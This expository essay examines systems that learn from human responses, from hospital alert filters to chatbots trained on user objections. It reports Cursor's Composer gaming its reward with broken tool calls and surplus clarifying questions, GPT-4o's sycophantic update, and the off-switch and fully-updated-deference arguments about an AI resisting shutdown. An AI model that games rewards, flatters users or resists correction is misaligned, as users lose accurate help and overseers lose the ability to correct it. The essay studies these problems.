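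*Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance* (Baron, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether clinicians will follow an alert, using records of 60,399 alerts from eight American hospitals. Each alert told a clinician that a laboratory test duplicated another and advised cancelling it. Clinicians were less likely to comply if the patient's earlier result had been abnormal or if the test was ordered outside a visit, such as after a phone call. Clinicians also differed in how often they complied. Given one alert that was followed and one that wasn't, the model would score the first as more likely to be followed 82% of the time.

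Baron and colleagues calculated from past records that the hospitals could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts, with fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests as a result. They did not test this by hiding alerts. Some of the extra tests might have been medically justified, since a doctor can have sound reasons to repeat an abnormal test.

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had already gone further. The number of different alerts that could interrupt its clinicians had grown from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe a program called SmartCDS, which by their account was the first machine-learning model to suppress alerts in practice. It dealt with reminders about the shingles vaccine. Clinicians had responded in some way to 16% of these reminders and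 ordered the vaccine after 5%.

SmartCDS ran in a daily cycle:

1. It added the previous day's data to its records and retrained.
2. It scored the next day's appointments by how likely the clinician was to respond to a reminder. The clinician's own record of responding to earlier reminders counted most.
3. It hid the reminder if the score was below a threshold, which the hospital had set so that about half of all reminders would fall below it.

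In a test on old data, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders that this rule would have hidden. The hospital then ran the program for six weeks in early 2019, turning it on one week and off the next. It hid 43.7% of reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the program on and 331 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That is encouraging because clinicians saw far fewer reminders and vaccinated about as many people. But with only three weeks of each kind, the trial could have missed a real loss of 20 or more vaccinations a week. Later work has not resolved this uncertainty. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that programs that learn how individual prescribers respond have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies.

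### A forecast of what people do includes their mistakes

SmartCDS and Baron's model both learned from how clinicians responded to alerts, without data on whether those responses were right. This matters because clinicians sometimes dismiss useful alerts. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of medication alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of them, and about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

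On those figures, clinicians would override roughly 733 of every 1,000 alerts, and about 293 of those overrides would be mistakes. A program that predicted every override correctly would be perfectly accurate by the usual measure. If it hid each alert it expected a clinician to dismiss, it would hide those 293 alerts along with 440 that clinicians were right to dismiss.

The mistakes were also concentrated in certain kinds of alert. Overrides were appropriate 98% of the time for warnings about duplicate drugs and 96.5% of the time for warnings about allergies. They were appropriate only 26.4% of the time for alerts that suggested a different drug or dose because of the patient's age, and 2.2% of the time for similar alerts about patients' kidneys. A hospital could probably show fewer duplicate-drug warnings safely, but a program that learns only from clicks has no basis for treating the kidney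 warnings differently.

Personalising the filter may make this worse. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) examined alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78% of them, and only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. The prescribers who overrode most often had slightly worse judgement than the rest. A filter based on personal history would hide the most alerts from these prescribers. Similarly, in the New York case, the chance of a doctor being shown a vaccine reminder for a patient depended partly on how often that doctor had ignored reminders about other people.

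However, people who frequently override a system aren't always wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined a sample of drug-interaction alerts overridden by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode them most, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

When a system correctly predicts that a clinician would ignore an alert, hiding that alert does the patient no harm, and the clinician might even pay more attention to the next one. But the clinician's habit could change if the hospital saw the bad overrides and retrained staff, rewrote the alert or showed it at a better moment.

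In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on almost three million alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict which ones users would accept. They used its predictions to propose simple rules for people to review, such as not showing a breast-screening alert for hospice patients. They compared some rules with changes the hospital had already made and asked clinicians about others.

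Of 1,727 suggested rules, 96 proved helpful, and those 96 together would have removed 9.3% of all alerts. Many of the others concerned alerts that the hospital had since retired. One good suggestion was to stop warning staff on the postpartum ward about painkillers that are unsafe in pregnancy.

Other suggestions correctly predicted which alerts clinicians would not accept, but following them would have been a mistake. One rule would have turned off an alert about patients at risk of suicide whenever the clinician belonged to a particular behavioural health department, because clinicians there tended not to accept it. Another would have stopped reminding nurses at one hospital to record children's weights. Clinicians who reviewed the rules rejected both and said the low acceptance rates might mean staff needed more training. A program that acted on its own forecasts would have turned off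 the alerts and hidden this possible need for training.

An override can have many causes. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends that managers track both the override rate and what happened to patients afterwards.

Some newer systems avoid copying clinicians by predicting something other than their choices. Stanford's SmartAlert predicts whether a repeat blood test will give much the same result as the last one, which the laboratory can check, and alerts the doctor if it probably will. Baron's model, by contrast, would have withheld alerts that doctors were unlikely to follow. Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *SmartAlert*, tested the system in a randomised pilot across 9,270 admissions at two hospitals, from August 2024 to March 2025. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54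 blood counts, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the control group, and the researchers found no harm on their safety measures.

In Taiwan, a system called MedGuard looks for prescriptions that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that it raised an alert for only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 57% of its alerts. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of that acceptance came from better targeting. The results suggest that a hospital can keep alerts rare without first learning which ones its doctors ignore.

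### Censored feedback

When a program hides an alert, it also removes the chance to find out whether the alert should have been shown. If a person is never offered a choice, there is no record of what they would have done, and this gap in the data is called *censored feedback*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the reminders their program hid.

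Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 vaccine reminders a month, 500 for patients under 65 and 500 for older patients. Clinicians accept 5 of the reminders for younger patients and 95 of those for older ones. The hospital then installs a filter that hides all the reminders for younger patients. A month later, clinicians read a new study and conclude that younger patients benefit from the vaccine too. They would now accept 50 of the 500 hidden reminders.

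| Month | Reminders shown | Accepted, on record | Reminders hidden | Would have been accepted, not on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no filter | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, filter on | 500 | 95 | 500 | 5 |
| 3, filter on, after the new study | 500 | 95 | 500 | 50 |

The filter does ten times as much harm in the third month as in the second, but the hospital's records of responses are the same for both, so it wouldn't detect the change even if it retrained the program every night. The hospital might notice if clinicians began vaccinating younger patients without a reminder, but the reminder exists because clinicians often forget.

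The problem would get worse if the software logged each hidden reminder as "no response". After three months, it would have recorded 5 acceptances from 1,500 reminders for younger patients, or 0.3%, when the true rate is now 10%. Each further month of hiding reminders would lower the recorded rate and so appear to support hiding them.

The same gap undermines the check that justified the New York filter. Chen and colleagues found that clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders it would have hidden, but they could calculate this only because the data came from a time when clinicians saw every reminder. Once a filter is running everywhere, nobody can repeat the calculation on new data. Zalando would face a similar problem if it permanently blocked low-ranked overrides, because neither the company nor the managers who proposed them would see how products sold at the blocked prices.

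Courts have long had this problem, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore had to develop new statistical methods to measure how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. If a court blocked all overrides because they were worse on average, it would lose the good ones too, and it would have no new overrides to learn from if blocking them was a mistake.

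Hiding alerts can also remove the ones that matter most. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute its alerts. When the researchers accounted for muting, the system could barely distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early on, and muting it also silenced later alerts, when treatment could have helped. The muting lasted for fixed periods and did not involve predicting what staff would do, but a program that learned from early dismissals could fail in the same way.

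Dismissals also help engineers find broken alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that went off by mistake whenever an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. A filter that learned from dismissals would soon have hidden the alert from those clinicians and left the fault in the software. As with the faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County, the overrides were most useful to people who investigated their cause.

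*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), which predicted individual doctors' responses to alerts at a Taiwanese hospital, proposes a partial remedy. The system would hide alerts that a doctor was likely to reject, or show them less intrusively, but would record them all and email the doctor a weekly report. The doctor could then spot a warning that should have been shown, though perhaps days after writing the prescription. The report would not show how the doctor would have responded at the time.

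New York's alternating weeks did provide that evidence, at least for clinicians as a group, because they saw all the reminders again every other week. A hospital that leaves its filter on can't make this comparison unless it keeps exempting some randomly chosen alerts.

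## Training language models on users' objections

People who object to a chatbot's answer tend to type out what was wrong with it, whereas a clinician who dismisses an alert often leaves only a click. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request and added feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. About 1% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, retries with feedback made up 83% of what users wrote.

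In conversation, a departure often comes with a partial explanation, which was missing in the cases of Goldberg's psychologists and the New York vaccine reminders. But it is hard to turn a sentence like "shorter, please" into a change in a model's weights.

### Re-scoring an answer after the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a language model can often fix an answer after the user complains about it. They use this ability to identify which words in the original answer were at fault.

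In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only". Training then goes like this:

1. Split the answer into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and record the probability the model gave each one when it wrote the answer.
2. Give the same model the same question again, but add the complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
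3. Don't let the model write anything new. Calculate how probable each token of the *old* answer is under the new prompt.
4. Compare the two probabilities for each token.
5. Adjust the weights so that, next time the model gets such a question without any complaint, tokens that gained probability become more likely and tokens that lost it become less likely.

The comparison in step 4 is a log-ratio. If x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, the token's score is

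Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the model gives a comma an 80% chance of following YES, but only 10% once the complaint is in the prompt. The comma's score is log(0.10/0.80), or about −2.1, so training pushes strongly against it. If YES went from 60% to 66%, its score is about +0.1, and training barely changes it. The word "wet" may also score close to zero, because each score takes the earlier tokens as given, and "wet" is an obvious continuation of "YES, water is" with or without the complaint. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would also have counted against the correct YES.

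The model has to use the complaint as an instruction. If it used the complaint only as evidence about the answer, the comma should become more likely, because people write such complaints when an answer contains extra words. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the score for a whole answer measures, on average, how much the user values it (minus a normalising term), but the proof needs assumptions about users and models that they call idealised.

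They trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to judge answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains shrank to about a point or less, and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

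These improvements are modest, but they do seem to come from the replies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in those conversations and ignored the replies, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the models trained on the replies were learning from objections to other models' mistakes.

The method can also fit a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, further training reversed what the model had learned. This suggests the method can follow changing preferences, though only after the user objects again. The researchers used the same model to play the user and judge the results, and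 they told it to ignore factual correctness. This part of the study therefore shows that the trained model learned to please the user, but not whether its answers stayed accurate.

If a user leaves without replying, the method has nothing to learn from. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 selected conversations ended after a single answer, and the researchers had to drop them. If the user changes the subject, say by asking for 27 × 4 after getting a draft email, the scores come out close to zero, as they should. Occasionally they are slightly positive, so a user who gives up on the email and moves on may be counted as slightly approving of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't tell a reasonable objection from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

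### Rewrites, and a profile of each user

When a user's message contains feedback, Jin and colleagues have the model use it to rewrite its earlier answer, then train the model to prefer the whole rewritten answer to the original.

Most requests get no feedback, and for those the method relies on the user's history. A language model first summarises each person's past conversations into a short profile, or "persona", which might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The model being trained then writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model uses the profile to score all 64, and the best and worst become the next training pair. In effect, the profile is another model of the judge, written in prose and used in place of the user's own objections.

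In comparisons where another language model acted as the user, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat ChatGPT's original answers 32.5% of the time before training. It won 54.9% of the time after training on the rewrites and with the profile in its prompt. Ten human participants preferred the trained versions to the untrained one in almost three quarters of the turns they judged.

Almost all of the improvement depended on a quality filter, which drops any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filter and 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues explain that real conversations contain a lot of noise, including feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests and feedback out of line with common expectations. Some of that surely is noise, but a traveller who stopped flying last month would also contradict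 earlier requests, and someone who knows a fact the system lacks may well say something unexpected. A filter built from past behaviour and general taste could discard both kinds of feedback.

### When reactions teach the wrong lesson

The studies so far trained on a fixed batch of conversations or a few hundred simulated exchanges. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the loop for much longer. By day, a small language model worked on 30 shopping tasks in a simulated online store. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp varied the judge and ran 127 of these "lives", which lasted from 14 days to a year in most designs.

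When its attempts were judged by the store's own score for the purchase, the model rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week, and a copy that ran for a year was still at 61. When the model judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, it peaked at about 52 on the sixth day, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then handed the judging to a separate program that read the user's reaction and never changed during a run. One version took polite surrender for success. A shopper who had wanted loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the program gave this its top score. Three of the five copies that learned from this judge collapsed after the first night, because only a few attempts had passed as successes and the failures among them made up most of the training. (Collapse here meant that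 the model stopped buying anything. Most of what it had to learn was to finish the purchase.)

The next version checked whether each reaction was a clear verdict on the result and ignored it if not. It misread only 1.0% of surrenders and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the older version. Four of five copies then stayed close to the best achievable score for two weeks. But clear verdicts are rare, so these copies learned from about two attempts a day. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, even though nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know what caused the decline.

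Reading people accurately also didn't help when they didn't know how things had turned out. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database in which the agent was supposed to cancel their flights or change their orders. They sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the accepted training examples were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models went from completing 23% of tasks to completing 4%. Copies trained on true outcomes also declined, to 13%, so bad examples can't explain the whole drop. The gap was clearest on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on true outcomes but only 2% after training on thanks.

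In these experiments, learning from reactions helped while the user could check the result and the judge kept failures out, but it decayed when failures slipped in or good lessons became scarce. All the users were simulated and the models were tiny by current standards, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to commercial systems. The point about customers who can't see the database doesn't depend on model size, because people who can check less will object less, whatever the quality of the work.

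### Composer

Programmers can check more of a model's work than most users can, because they can run the code. Cursor, the company behind Tab, also has a coding agent called Composer, which takes a request in ordinary language, edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains it on what users do. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests whether anything has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. By March 2026 the cycle took about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the data come from the same version of the model that is being trained.

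Composer's edits provide a training signal even when the programmer explains nothing. An edit that is still in the code later suggests that the programmer accepted it. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The rise in kept edits makes it less likely that the new version merely discouraged complaints, since that would not obviously lead programmers to keep more of its code. But the new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

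Composer also learned two ways of scoring well without doing better work.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a *tool call* in a format the software can parse. Cursor used to discard any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures would not count. Suppose it succeeds at six tasks out of ten, with a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, so its average reward is 0.2. If it breaks the call on the four tasks it would have failed, only the six successes remain and the average rises to 1, though it completes no more tasks than before. This is another case of censored feedback, but here the model learned to cause the missing data itself. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

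Composer also learned a second trick, which was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was penalised for bad edits but not for questions. This was harder to recognise as a fault because an assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, and Horvitz's thresholds call for a question when confidence is in the middle range. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to put off an edit never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

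Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people test the system, because people trying to get something done won't put up with it and will treat each trick as a bug to report. That seems right for a coding agent that keeps asking questions, but the argument is much less convincing for tricks that users enjoy.

### Why complaints fall

A drop in complaints, like Composer's, is good news if the proposals got better. In the YES or NO example, which is the ideal case, a user objected to some words, training removed them, and the next user gets the answer in the form they asked for.

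Complaints also fall when a system attempts less, because people have less to complain about. Composer attempted less when it asked surplus questions, and Tab withholds doubtful suggestions by design. Withholding suggestions is a practice older than Cursor. According to Jackson and colleagues' account of Tab, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub's Copilot calculated a score from 11 features of the situation, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, one rejection could make the next suggestion less likely to appear.

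A system can also leave its proposals as bad as they were and make people less inclined to object. Researchers call the tendency of a language model to agree with users, flatter them and back down when challenged *sycophancy*. (A system might instead change what people want until they agree sincerely, which is a different matter.)

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 28 April the company had begun to withdraw it.

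OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often does mean that something went wrong. But the update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

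OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop a sycophantic model from going out. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and decided to release the model. The user trial could hardly have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied on approval, and a flattering model would be expected to get more of it. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems of this kind, even when the metrics look good.

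OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes released together, and OpenAI doesn't report testing the new thumbs-up signal by itself. That isn't enough to conclude that thumbs-up buttons produce flattery. There is better evidence on whether people reward flattery.

### Do people reward flattery?

The most thorough study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

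They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

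A company that judged models by complaints and returning users would prefer the flattering model, while the other person in the conflict would probably prefer the critical one. The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery, although a system trained on approval would learn to avoid criticism either way. The study also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they did.

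Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to separating the two. They instructed versions of one model to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable or to be extremely agreeable, and gave a fourth version no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the extremely agreeable version 8.7%. But in studies with about 400 participants, the people who talked with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

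However, the two agreeable versions scored no better with users than the ordinary one. The ordinary model may already have been agreeable enough, since it went along with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. These results are clearer evidence that people penalise an assistant for challenging them than that they reward extra flattery. Participants discussed policy questions or got advice on their emails. They never faced the factual questions on which the agreeable model did so badly, so they had little chance to mark it down for being wrong. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version had advised them.

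Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance. They applied this test to three large human preference datasets that developers use for training. In all three, people leaned towards the more agreeable answer, but only weakly, and often when agreement was appropriate.

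The exception matters for systems that learn from their own users. When someone had made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, votes by ordinary users of a public chatbot site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. People judging answers in their own conversations are closer to the chatbot site's users than to these annotators.

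Profiles like those in Jin and colleagues' method carry a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user just before a question designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A description of some other person had almost no effect, so the models must have been responding to the fit between the profile and the question. The users were synthetic and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. But they suggest that information about a user makes it easier for a model to tell them what they want to hear.

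### Measurements that tell them apart

A hypothetical assistant receives 1,000 requests a month. At first it attempts all of them and gets 300 wrong. Users notice and object to 200 of the errors, and never object to a correct answer. The company retrains the assistant, and objections fall to 100. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| Version | Attempts | Wrong | Objections | Wrong but unchallenged | Right first time |
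|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| Better proposals | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 850 |
| Fewer attempts | 600 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Flattery | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 700 |

All three retrained versions of the assistant receive the same number of objections. Dividing objections by attempts identifies the assistant that attempts less, which has a rate of about 17%. It doesn't distinguish the better assistant from the flattering one, because both have a rate of 10%.

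A company could tell that an assistant has started avoiding work by counting its attempts and completed requests. At Cursor, a chart of how often Composer edited anything revealed that it was asking clarifying questions to avoid work. To learn whether the avoided work was worth attempting, a company would have to make the assistant try a random sample of it, just as a hospital would need to keep showing some of the alerts it would otherwise hide.

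To tell better proposals from flattery, someone other than the user has to check a sample of the answers. For code, that could mean running tests or looking for the same bug a month later. Edits that stay in the codebase are weaker evidence, because code can also stay when nobody looks at it. The most direct measure is the share of known errors that users catch. In the table, this share is two thirds for every version except the flattering one, where it is one third. A company could estimate the share from errors that independent reviewers have found, or by planting harmless errors in a test with volunteers.

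Researchers can also test a model for flattery without involving users, by keeping the facts fixed and changing what the user wants to hear. In one test, Naveed and Fain described the same quarrel from each side and counted how often the model told both people that they had done nothing wrong. In another, they asked for feedback on the same piece of work, once as a user who liked it and once as a user who didn't. An honest assistant should give much the same assessment both times, whereas one that has learned to avoid objections will tend to agree with the user.

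These checks need a fact, a test or at least a consistent standard to compare with. If a user wants a warmer tone in an email, their approval is most of what there is to measure, and an assistant that learns to write warmly has improved. Measurement is harder when a request involves both tone and a judgment that could be wrong, such as whether a warm email to an angry colleague is fair. The user's satisfaction with the tone can hide a mistake about the colleague, who gives the assistant no feedback.

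## When a system stops asking

People can object only to what a system shows them. The invented travel company removed the chance to object for 900 of every 1,000 bookings, on the grounds that the assistant was nearly always right about them. A thought experiment in decision theory about switching off a robot provides a way to calculate when this is sensible.

### What a question is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person can tell whether U is positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it has only a set of probabilities for U. It moves first, and it can:

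- act at once, which gives the person U, whatever U turns out to be;
- switch itself off, which gives the person 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

For a travel assistant, these options amount to booking, doing nothing and asking.

If the robot doesn't ask, it should act when the expected value of the action, E[U], is above zero, and otherwise do nothing. It therefore expects to achieve max(E[U], 0). If it asks, and the person decides well, they will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The person ends up with either U or 0, whichever is larger, so the robot expects to achieve E[max(U, 0)]. The *value of asking* is the difference between the two:

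E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because the person could always have picked whatever the robot would have done. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. They conclude that a robot unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is very confident that its action is good.

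Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person stops the action in the bad cases, so asking adds 2. Suppose the company then trains the system on past refusals, and the probability that a proposed action is wanted rises to 0.99. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.9, so asking adds only 0.2.

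So far, the questions have taken none of the person's time or attention. If each one takes time and attention that the person values at 0.5, the system should ask when it is 90% sure and stop asking by the time it is 99% sure.

| Probability that the person wants the action | Average result of acting at once | Average result of asking, before its cost | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
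| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 97.5% | 9.25 | 9.75 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 |

The system asks when the probability that the person wants the action is between 5% and 97.5%, the middle range in which Horvitz thought an assistant should ask. Below 5%, doing nothing is better than asking. At 97.5%, the expected loss from acting, a 2.5% chance of losing 20, equals the loss from asking, so above that the system acts without asking. Training on refusals doesn't change either limit, but it moves more and more cases above the upper one.

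On these numbers, the principal is better off when the system stops asking. Over 1,000 actions at 99% certainty, asking every time would reduce the total value by 500, while the ten mistakes it prevented would have reduced it by only 200. But the result depends heavily on how bad a mistake can be. If an unwanted action were worth −2,000, asking would still be worth 2 when the system was 99.9% sure. A system could therefore reasonably stop asking about hotel rooms but keep asking before it deletes files.

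The formula also leaves out an answer's effect on later choices. An answer today can improve forecasts for months, so a question may be worth asking even when the burden of asking slightly outweighs the benefit to the present choice. U also measures only how the action turns out, not anything the person gains from having made the choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot may need to ask even if it knows exactly what the person wants, because the person may know something important that it doesn't, such as the traveller's ear infection.

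### Fully updated deference

The system has less reason to ask as it learns, which matters little if it only books hotels. AI safety researchers worry about the same effect in much more capable systems. They want an AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, in case its designers have made a mistake. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that one proposed way to achieve this, making the AI uncertain about what people want, isn't enough.

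In the article's main example, an AI thinks three goals are equally likely to be right, and no outcome does well on all three. It starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first goal was wrong and gives each of the other two a 50% chance.

Suppose a compromise between the two remaining goals would score 50 out of 100 whichever is right, while people, who know which is right, would score 70 without the AI's help. If these were its only options, the AI should let them shut it down. But it could also stay on, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more skilfully than they could. If that would score 95, the AI would lose 25 points by letting them shut it down.

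The argument has six steps:

1. The AI's uncertainty about its goal responds to evidence. What it observes makes some candidates more likely and others less.
2. People's behaviour is evidence about which goal is right. If it weren't, the AI would have had no reason to defer to people in the first place.
3. The AI can therefore learn from people until further observation isn't worth the trouble. It averages over any uncertainty that remains, and from then on behaves as if it had one fixed goal.
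4. At that point it no longer expects to gain anything by deferring.
5. A capable AI can see this coming, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has finished learning.
6. Nobody knows how to write starting assumptions that would reliably lead the AI to what people really want, so the goal it settles on may be far from that.

If all six steps hold, an AI that starts out uncertain becomes as hard to correct as one that started with the wrong goal. Step 6 makes this a problem, because people would have much less need of an off switch if the AI reliably learned the right goal.

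If a designer tried to block step 3 by making the right goal impossible to learn from watching people, the AI would have no reason to let them decide, because it could learn nothing about the goal from their decisions.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to this argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reproduces. Russell mainly objects to step 6. He argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true goal a probability of zero. An AI that began with vague assumptions would gradually converge toward the true goal, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. He also considers small errors tolerable, because he thinks people would probably be much better off with an AI whose goal delivered 99.9% of what they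 could have had than with their own efforts alone.

Russell also answers step 5. Staying on to observe people is itself an action, and people might object to it, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain they would allow it, the original result applies, and the AI does best by announcing what it intends to do and letting people stop it.

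Yudkowsky replies that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects to lose more than it gains by collecting further evidence, just as the system in the table stops asking when a question would gain it 0.2 but lose it 0.5. He also thinks that every learning rule anyone can currently state would leave the AI with a disastrously wrong goal.

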